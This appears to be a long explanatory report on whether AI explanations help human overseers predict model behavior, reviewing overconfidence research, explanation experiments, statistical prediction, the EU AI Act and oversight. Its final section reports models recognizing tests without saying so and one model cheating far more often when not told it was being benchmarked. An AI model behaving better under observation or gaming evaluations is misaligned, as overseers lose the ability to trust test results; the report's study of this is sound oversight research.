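Confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. If the overseer had given every prediction a 69% probability, the calibration would have been perfect, but nobody could have used those numbers to decide which predictions to check. That requires higher confidence in right predictions than in wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

### A case history in four stages

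The psychologist Stuart Oskamp published the classic experiment on this problem in 1965, in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*. His 32 judges were clinical psychologists, graduate students in psychology and undergraduates. They read about the life of a real man, whom the study called Joseph Kidd, and answered 25 questions about his attitudes and typical behavior. Each question had five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

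The judges received the case history in four stages. After each stage they answered the same 25 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

| Material added | Accuracy | Average confidence | Answers changed, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 26.0% | 33.2% | – |
| Childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| High school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| Army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% | 8.1 |

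Between the first stage and the last, the judges' accuracy rose by less than half a question, while their overconfidence grew from 7 points to 25. They also changed fewer answers at each stage. They seem to have formed an impression of Kidd early on and interpreted the later material to fit it.

The study used only one case, and its questions were hard, which tends to make people overconfident in any experiment. But the questions were the same at every stage, so their difficulty doesn't explain why confidence kept rising. A more serious problem is that the study had no control group that answered the questions four times without new material. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from repetition, or from people feeling that they ought to be surer after reading more.

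### Football games and job applicants

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information. One of the studies, described in The Health Care Blog's *more information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), asked experts on college football to predict the results of games. The experts did not know the teams' names, so their predictions could not have suffered from loyalty to a familiar team, as the basketball predictions described earlier did.

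Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use additional information. Someone who could combine every fact correctly would be right to grow more confident with each useful one. In lens model terms, judges seem to account for more evidence making the outcome more predictable, but not for their weighting the evidence less well.

*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel, Culbertson and Madrid, 2016) found the same problem among people responsible for hiring. Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone* describes how managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to choose the better one. All the managers saw scores on tests of intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw scores from an unstructured interview. Those who saw interview scores were more overconfident, and their choices matched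 the employees' actual performance less closely.

In another study, undergraduates made similar choices and bet points on them. Those who saw interview scores were again more overconfident, and they lost more of their bets. Information overload is an unlikely cause, because the extra evidence was a score rather than a long transcript. The participants probably trusted interviews too much, as Dana and colleagues' interviewers did when they valued random answers.

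### Why explanations in particular raise confidence

Explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments on this effect. In one, by Ross and colleagues (1977), participants read a psychiatric patient's history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide. Afterward they judged that event more likely, even if they had known from the start that it was hypothetical.

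Koehler argues that to explain an outcome, people have to assume for a moment that it is true. They then interpret the evidence in a way that fits the assumption and search less for alternatives. Participants in these experiments mostly wrote their own explanations, and reading someone else's may have a weaker effect. But an overseer who reads that the hiring model rejected an applicant for lack of management experience has to make a similar assumption to follow the explanation.

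An explanation also supplies the kind of evidence people base their confidence on. Koriat and colleagues had participants list reasons for and against each of two possible answers, rate the strength of each reason, and then choose an answer. Participants' confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but only −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. A model that explains its answer usually gives reasons for it, so the reader gets more of the evidence that raises confidence and little of the evidence that should lower it.

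People also overestimate how well they understand how things work. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zippers and flush toilets. When participants tried to write a step-by-step account of how a device worked, they found gaps in their knowledge and lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices and natural phenomena than for facts, procedures or the plots of films.

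An overseer who has read a well-written account of a model's decision may have the same illusion about the model. Reading, unlike writing, doesn't force anyone to notice a missing step. If the overseer tried to write down how the model would treat a résumé that lists fluent Spanish, they might find that the explanation doesn't cover that case.

### Experiments with AI explanations

The most direct evidence comes from Hong and Roth's volunteers, who became much more confident in their predictions after reading GPT-4's explanations but hardly more accurate. In most other experiments, people judge whether an AI system's answer is right, or solve a problem with its help. These experiments show how explanations affect confidence, but the results may differ when people predict what the system will do.

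*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models' internal probabilities for the same answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.59 to 0.60.

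Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the text. The shortest messages gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Adding a short explanation raised people's confidence in the answer, and a long one raised it further. Yet the average AUROC was 0.57 for the shortest messages and 0.54 for the long explanations, so the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

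Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested people in stages, much as Oskamp had. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing an AI system's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heatmap.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
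|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the answer and explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer made participants more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation raised their confidence by a small but statistically significant amount, without improving their accuracy. Like Oskamp's study, this one had no group that answered a third time without new material.

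People can also believe an explanation helped them when it made their decisions worse. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on a simplified version of matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, but the group made significantly worse decisions than participants without highlights. In one example, the highlights missed a phrase about rising river levels, the only detail that set the correct article apart from the others. Highlights the researchers designed for this task did improve decisions.

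AI predictors may have a similar weakness. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge how far off another program's forecasts of a household's electricity use were. The two models always saw the data, the influence of each factor and the program's overall accuracy. In one experiment, they also read a written explanation of either the forecast they were judging or a different one.

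| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Of the same forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Of a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither explanation significantly changed accuracy. Explaining the wrong forecast raised confidence nearly as much as explaining the right one, though the increase for the wrong forecast was just short of statistical significance. Both increases were small, but they suggest that the presence of an explanation affected confidence more than its content did.

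Lukassen and colleagues found a larger effect when they corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked the same two models which forecasts were reliable. The models caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations but only 15% with them, because the explanations described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. With explanations, the models also recognized slightly more of the reliable forecasts, 98% instead of 95%, so an average over ordinary forecasts would have hidden the harm.

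### When confidence does not run ahead

More information sometimes makes people less overconfident. *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities* (Peterson and Pitz, 1986) asked people for a range that should contain the true value of a quantity 90% of the time. As in earlier research, the ranges were too narrow. But when people had more information, they gave wider ranges and predicted more accurately, so their overconfidence fell. When they had less, they made more extreme estimates and seemed more certain of them.

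The way people state their uncertainty could explain part of the difference from Oskamp's result. Someone choosing a range has to think about how wrong the estimate might be, whereas someone rating a chosen answer can concentrate on the reasons for it. The information was also more useful than in Oskamp's study, where accuracy barely changed and almost any increase in confidence was therefore unjustified.

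A narrative doesn't necessarily raise confidence either. In a preregistered experiment, Niessen, Kausel and Neumann gave people evidence for predicting performance either as narratives or as numbers. People thought the narratives were more informative, were more willing to use them, and gave them somewhat more weight, but confidence and accuracy did not differ between the two formats. The experiment compared two ways of presenting evidence, so it doesn't show what happens when people receive a narrative in addition to evidence they already have.

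Two recent studies of AI advice compared explanations with no explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 without an explanation, 5.78 with one kind of explanation and 5.70 with another. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted incomes or whether students would pass a class. GPT-4o's explanations did not noticeably change people's accuracy or how well their confidence tracked it. But participants followed the AI system more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation, including when the system was wrong.

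Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether it was right. This feedback may have kept confidence realistic in every group, but the study can't show whether it did because there was no group without feedback for comparison.

Explanations can also help enough to justify more confidence. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam with help from an AI system that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the system's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%. People with explanations corrected 47.5% of the system's errors, compared with 27.5% for people without them. A reader can check a verbal argument step by step, which is probably harder with a description of a visual pattern. An overseer can also check the logic of a model's stated reasons for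 a hiring decision, but that alone won't show whether they are its real reasons.

### What overconfidence costs

Explanations can slightly improve an overseer's predictions and still make oversight much worse, because an overconfident overseer checks too little. Suppose the overseer reruns the hiring model on an edited application whenever they are less than 80% sure of the result. Without explanations, they are 75% sure of each of 100 predictions and 75 are right, so they check everything and find all 25 errors. With explanations, they are 85% sure of each prediction and 76 are right, so they check nothing and miss all 24 errors.

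Overconfident people may also reject good advice. When participants in the visual puzzle study disagreed with the AI system, each additional point of confidence they had before seeing its answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to it. The researchers had told them that the system was right about 76% of the time, which was roughly twice the participants' own accuracy. The baseball experts described earlier made a similar mistake when they departed from a simple rule. But the puzzle participants formed their confidence before reading any explanation, so the result doesn't show that confidence gained from an explanation has the same effect.

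An explanation can instead make people too confident in the AI system. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people judged whether an employer had hired fictional applicants, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's recommendation. In the second half of the experiment, they also received a rating of each applicant's personality. The researchers told them that the AI system did not have this rating, so they had a good reason to overrule it.

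In the second half, participants who saw only the recommendation agreed with it 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who also saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw long reasoning. The personality rating, which the AI system did not have, raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without the reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Part of this difference may reflect a higher starting point, because seeing the reasoning had slightly improved decisions in the first half, when the AI system had as much information as the participants. Even so, participants who saw the reasoning made less use of the information that only they had.

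### Remedies that researchers have tested

Koriat and colleagues tested whether considering reasons against their answers makes people's confidence more realistic. In their first experiment, 73 people answered general knowledge questions, some in the ordinary way and others after listing every reason they could think of for and against both possible answers. Listing the reasons greatly reduced overconfidence, though people were still too sure of answers they gave a 90% or higher chance of being right.

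In their second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason for the answer had no effect, presumably because people had already thought of one. Writing a reason against it improved calibration, but writing one of each did not improve it significantly. When people wrote both, the reason against often only qualified the reason in favor. Overseers could have the same problem because they have already read the model's reasons by the time they start looking for contrary ones, so asking them for a single objection may not be enough.

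Someone else can also supply the objections to an AI's answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult science and math problems with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Some saw an argument for the answer, and others saw arguments for and against it.

| Material shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
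|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Arguments on both sides were the only material in this table that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each. The improvement over no explanation was about seven fewer wrong answers accepted out of 100, so the result needs to be tested with more people.

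Developers can also make the wording of an explanation match the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used versions of each explanation that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they analyzed only cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People's own answers to the exam questions did not improve. This method also requires the model's internal confidence to be reasonably accurate.

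Another remedy is to score people's predictions and show them how their confidence compares with their accuracy. Koriat and colleagues describe a training program by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people received this feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions. Their confidence became more realistic, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. People may simply have learned to state lower probabilities. The improvement did not carry over to questions with different content, so an overseer who has learned to predict one model's hiring decisions with realistic confidence might need new feedback for another task.

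## What explanations add to examples of past behavior

An overseer seldom has to predict a model's behavior from explanations alone. After a month of using the hiring model, a company has thousands of résumés with the model's decision on each. An overseer can read some of them to learn how often the model accepts applicants and which details tend to go with acceptance.

Examples of a model's decisions can fit more than one rule. Suppose the overseer reads 20 rejections, and all 20 applicants lacked management experience and sent résumés shorter than one page. These decisions fit a rule about experience and a rule about length equally well. The overseer could learn which rule the model uses from a true explanation that it looks only at experience, but also from its decision on a short résumé from an experienced manager. Several experiments since 2018 have therefore measured what explanations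 add once people have seen examples.

### What people assume before they see any examples

Without examples, people tend to expect an AI system to judge as they would. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked 631 people to predict which of two labels an image classifier had given to a photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on two thirds of them. People who saw no explanation correctly predicted 85% of its correct labels but only 33% of its errors. They missed errors most often in familiar categories, where they could easily see the right answer.

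Other participants saw heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifier, along with typical training images of both categories. They predicted 44% of the errors and 79% of the right answers, for an overall accuracy of 55%, compared with 50% without the explanations. But someone who recognized every photograph and always predicted that the classifier would be wrong would have scored 67%. The explanations also made people expect more errors even when the classifier was right. If the classifier had been right 90% of the time and people had predicted its errors and right answers at the same rates, the explanations would have lowered their accuracy from 80% to 75%.

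Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a formula for how a heat map changes people's first guess:

P(label | map) ∝ P(label) × P(map | label)

P(label) is how likely people think the label is before they see the map. P(map | label) depends on how closely the map resembles the one they would have drawn to justify that label. In one case, people expected the classifier to answer "toaster", but the map looked more like one they would have drawn for "quill", so they correctly switched to "quill". The researchers collected such drawings for 89 photographs and used them to predict other people's responses to the real maps. Predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 across photographs. The maps raised accuracy by 14 points on the classifier's errors but lowered it on 33 of the 89 photographs.

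People make similar assumptions about language models. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 people make nine choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. The same people then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. On every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals' predictions also followed their own choices. He and colleagues describe the two biases with a formula that amounts to

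prediction = H + r × (AI's choice − H) + ρ × (own choice − H)

where H is the average human choice. A perfect predictor has an r of 1 and a ρ of 0. Suppose people bet 50 tokens on average and the AI bets 80. Someone who would bet 30, with an r of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.2, predicts 50 + 15 − 4, or 61.

Assuming that others are like oneself is a reasonable first guess when nothing else is known. In a second experiment, another 300 people predicted other people's choices. They relied on their own preferences about as much as participants in the first experiment had, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted GPT-4o better, perhaps because people rarely see in ordinary use what a model would choose in situations like these.

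People who see an example of a model's behavior still have to decide which other cases it applies to. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) showed people one question that a language model had answered rightly or wrongly. They then asked whether this changed people's estimate of how likely the model was to answer another question correctly. For most random pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. Wrong answers changed estimates more often than right ones.

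The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, trained a program to imitate them, and compared its predictions with the performance of eight models. Of the eight, GPT-4 fit the predictions best if people used a model whenever they were at least 50% sure it would answer correctly, and worst if they required 99%, though the eight scores then differed by only about 0.01. In one case, Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions the players on a soccer team had swapped. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve another problem with almost the same wording, but it got that problem wrong.

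*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people make a related mistake. They expect an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who saw more errors used the system less, but whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

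### Experiments with both examples and explanations

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, studied a system that answered questions about photographs. Each of 280 participants saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 different photographs. Some predicted whether the system would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During the first 50 photographs, some participants received feedback after every prediction. Nobody received feedback on the last 50, which gave these results:

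| Method of prediction | Right or wrong | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common outcome | 58.3% | 13.4% |
| Most common answer to each question | – | 31.4% |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Fifty examples more than doubled people's accuracy at predicting the exact answer. The examples let them discover, for instance, that the system usually answered "no" when asked about rain, and that it gave the time as "daytime" rather than as an hour.

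Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested three kinds of explanation. One was a chart of the system's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves, and the other two were heat maps. None made a significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

Hase and Bansal's experiment, described earlier, gave a slightly better result. The 32 students made about 2,200 predictions about two programs, one that judged movie reviews and one that predicted incomes. LIME, which lists the features with the most influence, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. Another method, which showed a typical case that the program treated as similar, raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the effect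 of an edit, but not when they predicted the answer to a new input. Only these two of the 20 overlapping comparisons were statistically significant, so one of them could easily be due to chance.

A pair of movie reviews illustrates when the explanations helped. The program rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The students had to predict its rating after an edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made a few other changes. LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, both of which the edit kept. Five of six predictions were correct with LIME or the typical case, up from three.

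Another method, Anchor, looks for words that guarantee the program's answer. For a review that began "A bittersweet film", it named only "bittersweet". The edit replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation no longer applied. Students got only 7 of 13 predictions about this edit right, whichever explanation they saw.

The students' ratings of explanations did not reliably track these gains. On the income data, they gave a combination of four methods 5.1 out of 7, the second-highest score, although it improved their accuracy by only 0.3 points. For movie reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

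### When a few explained examples beat many plain ones

Hase and Bansal's students always saw the plain examples first, so practice may have contributed to their gains. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this by giving each kind of explanation to different people. They recruited 1,150 participants and analyzed data from about 240 for each of three image classifiers, about 30 per condition. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new ones. They did this three times, with new images each time, and saw explanations only while studying.

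The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds. The uninformative map marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are three of the six genuine methods in the experiment.

| Map shown with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
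| Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

The researchers had trained the classifier of huskies and wolves on biased data, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass. People naturally look at the dog in a photograph, but the Grad-CAM maps drew their attention to the snow. Participants predicted 77.6% of the classifier's answers after five examples with maps, compared with 62.9% after 15 examples without them.

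Explanations also helped participants predict how a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families, which most people can't tell apart. They did not help with a classifier that often confused two species of fox. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. A map that highlights a fox's ears helps little if the reader can't tell which feature of the ears matters. In the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. The maps' scores on a standard test of faithfulness did not predict which ones would help.

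### Explanations under a shift in inputs

An explanation could be most valuable when new inputs differ from the old ones. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested this with yes-or-no questions on 12 subjects, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and requests for harmful help. Each question came from a template with five blanks, and each blank had 15 possible phrases. The researchers kept some phrases out of the examples and used them only in the test questions.

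The predictor, GPT-4, saw the 10 most similar examples and estimated the probability that the target model would answer yes. The researchers measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = y × log(y ÷ p) + (1 − y) × log((1 − y) ÷ (1 − p))

where y is the target model's real probability of answering yes and p is the prediction. The error is zero when the two are equal. If the target model answers yes with a probability of 80% and the predictor estimates 60%, the error is about 0.09. The table shows the average errors for two small language models, so lower numbers are better.

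| Method | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, examples only | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With contrasting examples | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| With self-explanations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With words ranked by attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| With words ranked by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably improved on examples alone. The only one with a lower average error for either model was the contrasting example, a similar question to which the model had given a clearly different answer. This is one more example of past behavior, although researchers count it as an explanation. For Vicuna, self-explanations more than doubled the error, from 0.12 to 0.27, on questions about whether a model knows its own situation.

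GPT-4 could use good explanations. Mills and colleagues made an artificial target model that followed a simple formula. GPT-4's error in predicting this model fell from 0.54 to 0.30 when it read a rough description of the formula, and to 0.16 when it received the exact weights. The researchers also had ten people spend 40 hours each making the same kind of predictions about language models. Explanations made no clear difference to the people's overall results either, although self-explanations and lists of important words helped them predict hiring decisions.

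Mayne and colleagues later found that self-explanations improved predictions, but their predictors had seen only one past answer. The explanations might have added less if the predictors had also seen ten similar decisions. In Colin and colleagues' study, explanations helped most when they drew attention to something people would have missed even after seeing examples.

### Statistical prediction of AI behavior

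A fixed rule can also use the record of past behavior, as in the studies that Meehl reviewed. The simplest rule assigns each type of case its own past rate. In the experiment with photographs, predicting the most common answer to each question was right more than twice as often as predicting the most common answer overall. It was also right more often than people who received no feedback.

Suppose the company has tested 2,000 edits to résumés, and 100 of them (5%) changed the hiring model's decision. The decision changed for 40 of the 200 edits that concerned management experience (20%) and for 60 of the other 1,800 (3.3%). Using a separate rate for each type of edit gives better predictions than using the overall rate. Under Meehl and Rosen's rule, it also changes how strong a warning sign must be before the company should predict a change.

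Dividing cases into smaller and smaller groups eventually stops helping because each group's estimated rate becomes too uncertain. With 400 cases and a true rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With 20 cases, it is roughly 10 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

Telling people about such patterns can help them work with an AI system. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who read descriptions of how an AI aid behaved did better at classifying reviews and birds. With satellite images, the descriptions helped at first, but by the end people who read them did about as well as people who had no aid. The study measured how well people classified the items, not how well they predicted what the aid would do.

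A program can also learn from the record which cases a model will get wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained several small neural networks to predict their system's failures. A network given the probabilities the system assigned to all 1,000 of its possible answers was right 81% of the time, compared with 73% for one given the question and a heat map and 65% for one given the question and the photograph. The heat maps therefore contained information about failures, even though they hadn't helped people. But people given feedback scored 76% after only 50 examples, far fewer than the networks had trained on.

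Language models now do this for much less structured behavior. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model trained on a target model's record can predict the effects of edits as well as the target model can, so an overseer can build such a predictor without the target's cooperation.

Rare behaviors are harder to predict because a sample may not contain any. Suppose an overseer checks n independent decisions and finds no violation. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the sample, which is approximately

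p = 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 decisions without a violation, the true rate could still be 0.3%. A company that screens 100,000 applicants a year could then expect up to 300 violations. The overseer would need about 300,000 decisions without a violation to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

An overseer can learn more from a sample by running each application many times and recording how often the violation occurs. If a few unusual applications produce it in 2% of runs and most never do, similar applications deserve a closer look. To estimate the risk for the whole population of applications, the overseer must still assume how common the unusual ones are.

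### Running the model again

An overseer with access to an AI system can change one line of a résumé and run the system on both versions. The result shows what the edit does in that case, so the overseer doesn't have to trust an explanation or find similar cases. Parole boards could not test the effect of a job this way, because they could not release the same prisoner twice, once with a job and once without. They had to compare different prisoners, who differed in many other ways.

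Since a model's answers can vary from run to run, one run of each version is not enough. Suppose the hiring model recommends an interview in 12 of 30 runs without fluent Spanish and in 21 of 30 runs with it. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24. Thirty runs of each version are therefore enough to detect a large effect, but Arcuschin and colleagues found biases of only 3 to 5 points. Reducing the margin of error to 4 points would take about 1,250 runs of each version if the model recommends an interview about half the time.

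The overseer also has to decide which edits to try. A résumé with 40 details allows 40 tests that each remove one detail and 780 that each remove two. A detail's effect may also differ between résumés, because fluent Spanish could matter for a sales job but not for a warehouse job. An explanation can save many runs if it directs the overseer to the right detail, as the heat maps directed people to the snow. The overseer can then check the explanation by running the model, so a wrong one wastes some time but doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong prediction.

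### Limits of past behavior and reruns

Past rates are hard to apply to a new kind of case. Suppose a nurse who has retrained as a programmer applies for a job, and the hiring model has accepted 60% of programmers but only 20% of people changing careers. The applicant belongs to both groups, and the record does not show which rate predicts the decision better. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Running the model would reveal its decision on this applicant, but only once the application exists. ALMANACS does not show how well examples predict behavior in entirely new situations, because its test questions put new phrases into familiar templates.

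A record may also become outdated when a developer replaces the model. In ALMANACS, hiring decisions were the easiest subject to predict for one target model, with an error of 0.02 from examples alone, and among the hardest for the other, with an error of 0.10. An overseer can run the new model on old applications to see what has changed, but this won't reveal changes in how it treats applications unlike any of the old ones.

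More test data does not help if the model behaves differently during tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of Claude models' internal activity sometimes referred to a test that the models never mentioned in writing. If a model follows the rules more closely when it recognizes a test, thousands more tests will give a more precise estimate of how often it breaks the rules in tests, not in real use. Records from real use avoid this problem, but they contain a dangerous behavior only after it has happened.

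Some actions are also too dangerous to try. An overseer can safely ask the hiring model for another decision, but can't safely let an AI agent with access to a bank account attempt a transfer 30 times. The usual substitute is a simulated bank, but the agent may recognize that it isn't real. Long conversations are hard to repeat because if an edit changes the model's second reply, the user's next message no longer fits, and someone has to guess what the user would have written instead.

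## Using explanations to oversee AI

European law will soon require the developers of some AI systems to help people interpret the systems' output. Leading AI developers already search their models' internal activity and written reasoning for signs of misconduct. A monitor can catch a model cheating without predicting when it will cheat again, but an overseer deciding whether to keep using the model needs that prediction.

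### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, deals with explanations mainly in Articles 13, 14 and 86. All three concern high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants.

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the companies using it can interpret its output. The system's instructions for use must describe its capabilities, limitations and accuracy and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output.

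Under the current rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, notice when something goes wrong, overrule the system and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help, but it doesn't set a test of whether they do, so a developer could supply an explanation with every decision without measuring whether it helped overseers.

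Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the company that made a decision about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected job applicant might learn that a recruiter followed the model's recommendation, mainly because the applicant lacked management experience. The article doesn't expressly require the company to find out whether a change to the application, such as adding fluent Spanish, would have changed the result.

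An article published by AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms and society, argues that this right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU's data protection law already contains a similar right. However, the data protection rule covers only decisions made without a person, while Article 86 also applies when a person decides based on an AI system's output.

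The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, partly because technical standards were late. The articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose fixed dates over a proposal to tie the start to readiness. The provisions they did not postpone, including Article 86, began to apply by August 2, 2026.

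It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify hiring software as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A private company that starts using a hiring model in 2026 and never changes its design might therefore never have to comply. Developers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

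### Signs that a model suspects a test

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the models' awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized". Readers therefore can't rely only on what a model writes to tell whether it suspected a test.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in transcripts of automated tests. An investigator reviewed the transcripts with tools that read the model's activations, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, forum post) reports that 43% of transcripts scored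 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

To judge how far to discount the test results, readers of the card need to know how much suspicion changes the model's behavior and in which direction. As cheema points out, the card gives little information about either. The 43% figure would be the same whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) offers some evidence from an experiment it describes as very tentative. The companion model Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When a line at the start of the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. A company that estimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate from the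 prompt with the line would expect 70 cases in 1,000 such tasks, but would get 340 if real use resembled the prompt without it.

Researchers can also measure the effect by changing the model's activity. A February 2026 system card from Anthropic describes attempts to suppress a model's internal representation of being tested, followed by repeated audits of its behavior. This is closer to an experiment than describing the model's activations is, because researchers change the suspected cause and observe the result.

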